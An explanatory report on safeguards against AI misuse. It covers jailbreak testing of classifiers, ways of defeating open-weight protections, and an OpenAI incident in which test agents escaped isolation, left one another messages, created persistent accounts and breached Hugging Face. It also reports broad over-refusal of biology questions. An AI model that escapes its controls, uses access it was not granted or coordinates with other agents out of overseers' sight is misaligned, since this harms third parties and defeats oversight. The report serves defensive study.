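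For the main test, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report had seemed to do so, but only because a programming mistake let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Enforcement therefore depends on the simple program that acts on the classifier's result as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

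The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent attacking the prototype, and the later version faced only automated tests, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

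Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers, using a sample of the human attackers' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model with no trained refusals and about 14% against one with them. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The model's own refusals therefore did little to stop determined attackers.

### A cheaper system in 2026

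Further testing uncovered attacks that the two classifiers missed because they examined requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the computation required rose by half.

To save computing power, the team divided the work into two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first check can be fairly sensitive.

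In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model already calculates while writing. Its score is

score = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of the model's internal numbers at that point, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In use, the system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. The probe costs almost nothing because the main model has already done most of the calculation.

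The team ran this version on live traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. In the table, a high-risk weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by attackers | High-risk weaknesses found | Live traffic flagged | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) |
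|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in computing cost is large and convincing. The evidence for better protection is weaker. Attackers found only one weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if it were no better than the earlier pair. The reduction in false refusals also looks smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the earlier pair already flagged only 0.073%.

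### What outside testers found

Expert attackers outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, then reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had previously achieved one complete success against Constitutional Classifiers in more than 3,700 hours.

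The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to UKTN (2025), although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, compared companies' models by the estimated cost of breaking them. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI tried only its own attacks, so a better attacker might spend less than $14,000.

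These results suggest that the best classifiers delay a skilled attacker rather than stop him. A delay is more useful on a hosted service than on a stolen file, because the provider still holds the model and can respond. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers reported a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. But the provider can only respond to attacks it learns about.

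### When nearly every alarm is false

Prohibited requests are probably a tiny share of all traffic, and this makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The classifier catches 95 prohibited requests and misses five. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is prohibited. Spending five minutes reviewing each flagged request would take about 840 hours. If the provider closed accounts automatically, it could cut off up to 10,000 honest users to stop at most 95 dishonest ones.

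Security testers will receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms because their legitimate work looks like an attack. Suppose vetted testers send 100,000 of the requests and receive 8,000 of the false alarms. The service would be refusing 8% of their requests, although it had approved them for that kind of work. Suppose also that one of the 100 prohibited requests comes from a vetted account.

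The provider could move the testers to a separate service that doesn't block this kind of request. On the public service, the classifier would then catch about 94 prohibited requests and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 22 would be genuine. Reviewers would have a fifth as much work. The vetted testers would no longer have 8,000 requests wrongly refused, but roughly one more prohibited request would get through.

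That one request, if it succeeds, might cause more harm than several successes on the public service, because vetted users often have the more dangerous model. The provider should therefore keep logging and reviewing the testers' work even when it stops blocking their requests. It can also judge those requests by a narrower standard, such as whether the system they are testing is on their approved list.

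A limit on attempts, which works well for a PAL, also depends on this separation. If the public service closed an account after five flags in a month, and each harmless request had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a user who sent 1,000 harmless requests that month would have about a 0.4% chance of losing the account. A vetted tester on the same service would reach five flags after about 60 requests on average.

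### Refusing too much on purpose

A developer can reduce missed attacks by lowering the classifier's threshold, but the classifier also blocks more honest requests as a result. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called the gap between these and the dangerous requests a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak might then unblock only requests within that margin. Anthropic argued that restricting some topics broadly let it release the model sooner for everything else.

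Safeguards that block too broadly also stop harmless use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology questions going to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results then mostly went through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The reduction, which Anthropic measured itself, shows that much of the original refusal came from an imprecise rule.

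Passing a blocked request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, provided the service tells the user. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less information, but honest users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and they may rely on a worse answer without realising it.

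### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

A person who borrows or steals a vetted account passes the exact checks and gets the looser screening meant for its owner. The best-known reported case involves Claude Mythos Preview, the Project Glasswing model.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) added that they had been using the model since then, though not for cyberattacks. Both articles draw on Bloomberg, which relied on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and a person familiar with the matter.

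Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread further. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, mentions the case but cites a news report and adds no independent evidence. The access probably happened, given the live demonstration, but the public doesn't know exactly how the group got in or how much they used the model.

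If the reports are right, the contractor's credential was valid and the login check worked as designed. Content screening would have found little, because the group reportedly avoided hacking. The provider would have needed to notice that several people were using one person's access, perhaps from unfamiliar places or at unusual hours. A hardware key makes it harder to share an account remotely, but it doesn't stop a contractor from typing in requests for his friends.

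Someone can also gain an authorised user's access by stealing their credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts at misuse have involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such attempts are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic's new system looks for signs of a stolen credential and alerts the customer, whose staff can check whether the employee made the requests because they know the employee's work better than the provider does.

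### Harmless parts of a harmful task

A person can split a prohibited task into questions that each look innocent. If they ask 20 such questions through four accounts over two weeks, a classifier that reads each exchange separately may never give a high score. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping data for 30 days, since its systems have to compare activity across sessions and accounts. This is also a strong argument against deleting each exchange as soon as it is scored.

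Connecting the parts is difficult even with good records. The same questions might come from a student, a journalist and two engineers who have never met, so a system that links accounts too readily will create false alarms. An attacker can also wait until the records expire or ask different companies for different parts. In the second case, the companies would have to share sensitive information about their users to see the whole pattern.

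### Copying a capability through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training their own model to imitate the answers. Developers call this distillation. The new model is usually not an exact copy, but it may be good enough for the customer's purpose, and the customer can run it without the original provider's safeguards.

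Distillation partly undoes the main advantage of a hosted service, because closing an account doesn't remove what the customer's own model has already learned. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had found large-scale attempts to distil its models, and it added classifiers that pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

Limiting how many questions each account can ask also slows down anyone trying to copy a model from its answers. If copying takes a million answers and each account can ask 1,000 questions a day, one account would need about two years and nine months. A thousand accounts would need only a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Identity checks make that harder. Anthropic's classifiers still have to distinguish copiers from large honest customers, who may also send a million varied questions.

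Content safeguards only partly protect against distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers. If the service never gives detailed answers about a forbidden subject, the copy can't learn them directly. It can still learn general skills, such as how to plan a long programming task, and its owner can add the forbidden subject through further training. A vetted user who distils a model with looser safeguards could copy more, which is a reason to limit how much vetted accounts can use the service too.

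### Agents that go beyond their permission

In all these cases, a person intends the misuse. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, can also exceed its permission when the person who started it did not intend it to.

This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws. Its staff had authorised the tests and switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could get software packages from an internal store, but the company's controls were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

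OpenAI says in its technical report that agents got past those controls on 8 July through a flaw in the store. They then looked for material that would help them complete their test tasks, and some inferred that it might be on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used Hugging Face credentials exposed online and flaws in the company's systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

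Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that there had been earlier warnings. In May, agents used the store to leave messages for one another, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but they decided it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. The company took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

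OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so any delay its controls caused did not help.

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public services would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, since the tests ran without those safeguards, but it is the company's own judgement after the event. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings depends mainly on OpenAI.

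Other organisations besides OpenAI have had this problem. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. All these cases come from testing, often with reduced safeguards, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in everyday use.

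### Permissions for each action

Checking the user at login is not enough when an agent may take hundreds of actions before the user looks at the result, so the service can check each action. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) from its permissions to use them. A network connection is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may contact only one server is a permission. They recommend removing affordances the task doesn't need and limiting permissions for the rest to the minimum, a long-established security rule called least privilege.

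The engineer who is checking the hospital booking program might give her agent these rules:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the program's source code | allowed |
| Run tests on the company's test server | allowed until the project ends |
| Install software | only from an approved list |
| Contact any other computer | blocked |
| Change the live booking system | a person must approve each change |

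Most of these checks are exact. A program outside the model can compare an address with a list without judging the agent's intentions, so the agent can't change the result with a persuasive explanation. Anderson's conditions apply again, so every action must go through the check and the agent must not be able to alter it. A rule can still fail if the program that applies it has flaws. In OpenAI's tests, agents got out because of flaws in the software enforcing the boundary.

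Each agent should also have its own credential, valid only for its task. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for the software store. Sharing a credential makes it hard to tell from the records which agent did what, and cancelling it interrupts every workload that uses it. Cancelling the credential also may not end an agent's access, because one agent had used its access to create a new, persistent user account. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads after the July outage.

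Permitted actions can still combine in ways nobody expected. The agents at OpenAI set up their first message board without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential already let them write to the store. A stricter rule could have given them read-only access. But designers can't foresee every combination, so the service still needs to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions.

The remaining safeguard is human approval. If an agent takes 500 actions a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds takes more than four hours, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues also warn that a future system might manipulate an uninformed user into giving it more permissions. It makes more sense to ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse or reaches outside the project, and to have someone other than the agent describe what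 the action will do.

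## Protecting a model whose weights have left the provider

On a hosted service, the login, permission lookup, screening and review of records all take place on the provider's machines. Someone with a working copy of the model, whether published or stolen, can run it elsewhere without these checks. Unless special hardware restricts the copy's use, only protection built into the model itself can limit what that person does with it.

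### What a holder of the weights can do

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for measuring what open models can do without their safeguards, points out that access rules can't apply to weights that anyone can download. A developer can publish a safeguard classifier with the weights, which an honest company may well use, but a dishonest holder will leave it off.

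Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, report that a few steps can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken the refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess the whole range of modified models that could follow a release, as well as the one they publish.

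Once other people have copies of a model, its provider can no longer repair a mistake in those copies. Anthropic could replace a weak classifier on Fable 5 within weeks because it still held the model. The developer of a published model can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working. The same is true of a leaked model. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre warning that one person is enough to leak a model.

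Researchers have tried four ways to build protection into the weights themselves. They have trained passwords into models, trained models to resist alteration, left dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and confined such knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

### Passwords trained into the weights

The best evidence on trained-in passwords comes from an experiment that had a different purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models to find out whether a developer's tests would reveal them. In the programming task, for example, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

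Recovering the hidden ability took very little further training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a single good example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The model had probably kept the ability and learned only when to use it, so a small change to the weights was enough to alter that behaviour.

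Separate passwords for separate subjects didn't help much either. Training on examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, so a developer couldn't rely on two passwords to lock cybersecurity and biology separately. In a test with very small models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later, though the amount was still small.

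Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their locks resist further training, so locks designed to do so might last longer. Training also recovered the locked ability less reliably when they had no good examples and could only grade the model's own attempts. An ability that nobody outside the developer can demonstrate may therefore be harder to unlock.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a trained-in password as a form of access control. They trained models to answer medical questions only when an authorised user put a key, a string of ten random tokens, in front of the question. One version, built on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point.

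Guessing the ten-token key is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible keys. Liu and colleagues tried 30 random wrong keys on each model and none worked, although this doesn't show whether a nearly correct key would. More seriously, they didn't test whether further training could unlock the models. Password-locked models were easy to unlock this way, so a person with the weights probably wouldn't need the key.

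All authorised users of a SudoLM model share the same key. If it leaks, the developer can train a new key into the next version but can't change the copies already in circulation. On a hosted service, the provider could replace the whole model, and SudoLM would let it serve doctors and the public with one model instead of two. But an ordinary permission lookup outside the model is a more reliable way to check who is a doctor.

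### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Their method, called TAR, starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. The computer then simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, measures how well they do, and adjusts the weights so that the same attacks would work less well. It repeats this 750 times. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

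a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (ordinary ability lost)

For biosecurity, the team set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1. The second term is necessary because filling the model with random numbers would stop every attacker but also make the model useless to honest users.

The team attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually for 500 steps. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science and hacking, where random guessing would score 25%.

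| Subject | Unprotected model | Earlier unlearning method (RMU), after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The protection was less reliable than these averages suggested, and it lowered the general knowledge score by about ten percentage points. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the biosecurity model, running each five times with random variation between runs. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought the score back to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

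An average is a poor measure here because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a single run has a 20% chance of removing the safeguard, five runs have a 67% chance, and the attacker loses only computing time when a run fails.

The protected model had also lost more ability than the first tests showed. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. Authorised users would have found it nearly useless for this work. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's inventors had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but claimed only hundreds in a later version of their paper.

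Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. One common rating means that a safe resists an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. That may be long enough for the police to arrive, but nobody is likely to interrupt someone fine-tuning a stolen model at home.

Newer work has not overturned this result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps when outside testers attack it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that some attackers don't need fine-tuning. Simple, well-known attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for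 a 2026 machine learning conference, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

The methods have been difficult to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests, which should at least make it harder for a developer to test its safeguard only against attacks it can withstand.

### Leaving the knowledge out

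Post-training methods such as TAR are meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning it in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

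The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens. About 92% of documents passed, and in the stricter version the team discarded the rest. In a less strict version, the team ran a small classifier on the suspicious documents from the last phase of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

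They then fine-tuned the models on biology text for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much as earlier methods could. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a model that honest companies will adapt to their own work.

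Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on the attacker. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the text used to train the model, and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A forum post called *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous documents would be harder to collect. The difficulty of getting data might stop a lone amateur, but a government weapons programme would have its own documents.

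Filtering also failed when the models were given the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and supplied each with the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand what they read. Adding circuit breaking made it harder to get answers this way, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. A person who has found the right paper could often read it themselves, so the model may add little. The model would add more as part of an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

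The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and sometimes made things worse. Other studies found that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with anything. Their evidence covers only one subject, small models and multiple-choice questions, so nobody yet knows how well a filter would protect a much larger model.

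### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

If a data filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it like any other. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls which weights store it.

During training, the computer calculates a gradient, a list showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. Normally it changes all of them. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for a sensitive subject and steers what the model learns about that subject towards them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced an improved version called selective gradient masking. When a document has the label "sensitive", the update is

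reserved weights: new value = old value − η × gradient

all other weights: new value = old value

where η sets the size of the step. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

Sensitive documents without a label also changed mostly the reserved weights, apparently because the model had already begun to store the subject there. Labelling mistakes therefore did less damage than they do to a filter. In a test on Wikipedia that aimed to remove biology, the method kept more of the model's other knowledge than two filters did for the same loss of biology knowledge. One filter removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

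Wikipedia is tiny compared with the text used to train a leading model, so this is early evidence. The method is attractive for use control because one training run produces two models. The developer can publish the version without the reserved part and keep the complete one on its own machines.

### A lock or a removal

A lock leaves the capability in the model, so an authorised user can unlock it at once, even offline. But anyone who breaks the lock can use the capability too, and the locks tried so far break easily. Removing the capability protects much better against misuse by someone who holds the file, but authorised users with the same file can't use it either.

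| Approach | Is the capability in the published file? | What a holder needs to get it | How an authorised user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in password | yes | the password, or a little further training | the password |
| Tamper-resistant training | often, despite the attempt to remove it | further training, perhaps in several runs | another model |
| Filtered training data | mostly not | dangerous documents, or long training on them | another model, or documents from the provider |
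| Removable part | mostly not, after deletion | relearning, or a copy of the complete model | the complete model |

Removing a dangerous capability from released weights becomes use control only if the developer also keeps a fuller model under its own control and lets authorised people use it. The separate capsules of the earliest American nuclear bombs worked in a similar way, but a capsule fits only one bomb at a time, and its owner can take it back. If a developer sends the complete model to an approved laboratory, the laboratory can keep and copy it. The developer therefore has to provide the dangerous capability through a hosted service, which requires the accounts, classifiers and reviews that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

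O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which a provider could host one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. This would work because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering. The provider can revoke access to the library without changing the model, although a user may already have saved the answers.

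Removal is probably a poor fit for cybersecurity. Most people who ask a model about biology can do without the dangerous facts, but finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it, so removing those skills would make the model worse for every programmer. The strongest evidence for removal comes from biology, while developers already run large trusted access programmes in cybersecurity.

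### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute, notes that Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Anthropic said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". The post reports no known campaign for a ban openly led by a major organisation. Some members of the Trump administration dislike open weights because the best open models are Chinese, but they had not asked for a full ban.

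The case for open weights rests largely on the "always" half of the always/never rule. Users who have the weights can't lose access because a company changes its policy or a government issues an order. Mythos 5's vetted defenders lost access that way in June 2026. Astral Codex Ten compares users of open models to independent farmers who own their land, and users of hosted models to serfs. Open weights also let a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to anyone. Scientists can inspect and alter the model, and much of the research on tamper resistance depends on models that anyone can download.

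Supporters also argue that restrictions mainly hurt honest people, because criminals would get foreign or leaked models anyway and defenders need good tools to resist them. This is a strong argument against banning a model when equally capable weights are already public, since releasing another adds little risk. It is much weaker for a model much more capable than anything already public, because publishing that model would give criminals the capability. Some signatories sell chips or computing power, so they would probably profit from wider use of open models.

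The case for restricting the release of weights is that a developer can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous, and no safeguard trained into a model has held up well enough to count on.

How long restricting a model protects people depends on how far open models lag behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), using data from 2025, put the gap at about a year, while Astral Codex Ten estimates six months. Suppose defenders need nine months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. They would finish three months early if the gap is a year, but if it is six months, criminals would have an equally capable open model for three months before the repairs are complete.

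Astral Codex Ten predicts that open weights won't be sustainable in the long run, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but act quickly after a small one. AI would probably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so the first serious attack would lead to a ban in time. It concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no smaller attack to serve as a warning.

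He is probably right about the politics, but a ban after the first attack would stop only future releases. It would not remove the weights that people have already downloaded, which may include the model used in the attack. Waiting is therefore safer for hacking, where each incident is usually limited and defenders can repair the flaw, than for biology, where a single success could kill many people.

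*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a middle way, in which developers keep releasing weights but invest much more in safeguards that survive modification. It says these methods, including unlearning, are still at an early stage. Until they improve, a more practical middle way is to decide whether to release each model by assuming that somebody will remove every safeguard. Before release, the developer would fine-tune a copy for misuse, measure what it can do, and publish the original only if the fine-tuned copy adds little to what people can already get. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls such worst-case tests a necessary step.

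OpenAI deliberately trained versions of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for misuse and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests before release. Even a careful test shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve, since someone may later find better training data or a better method. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin below the danger threshold.

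## Guarding the weights and adding hardware locks

No safeguard trained into a model has reliably held up against someone who has the weights and is determined to defeat it, so a developer who wants to restrict a dangerous model has to keep other people from getting its weights. If a thief gets them anyway, special hardware might still make them hard to use. In Stevens's terms, guarding the weights lowers the chance that security fails, and hardware locks lower the chance that the model is used after security has failed.

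### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and military takeover, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

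| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | only relevant staff have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | weights stay on servers, staff log in with hardware keys, outsiders test the system |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | a few central copies, restricted ways of using them, two independent layers of security |
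| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | hardware limits on outgoing data, protected processors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

An independent layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each independent layer, he has a 4% chance of getting through two and a 0.16% chance of getting through four. His chance is higher if one bribed administrator can open several layers. Extra layers also don't protect a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, so RAND treats gathering the weights in a few monitored places as a condition for most other protection.

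States are much harder to stop than criminals. For example, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur trying to exploit an existing flaw in the software that runs a model might have less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. RAND thought that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

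In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for SL5, which they want AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to protect against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

### Where developers stand

Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 in December 2026, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The article relays a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people for the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*,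 put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic itself acknowledged in August that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, which doesn't contradict the rating.

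These ratings suggest slow progress. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of the non-profit Palisade Research guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. If he was right, the two companies have gained at most about one level in almost three years, while their models have become far more attractive to steal. An article on the assessments from the Israeli news site ynet, *חשש בארה"ב*, notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

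Companies can reach SL3 with existing technology. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides it into 262 controls that a company should be able to introduce within six to 12 months. The main obstacle is probably that strict security slows down research. ynet reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors.

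Outsiders have few ways to check a company's progress on securing its weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 developers' policies include commitments on weight security, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that such policies sometimes lack independent audits. The public therefore learns about weight security mostly from the companies and anonymous sources.

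### Limiting how much data can leave

The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, so copying them over a network takes time:

time = amount of data ÷ transfer rate

Copying a terabyte takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second. A developer who limits how fast data can leave therefore has more time to notice a theft and cut the connection. This limit acts before the thief has a working copy, whereas a lock on a warhead delays someone who already has the warhead.

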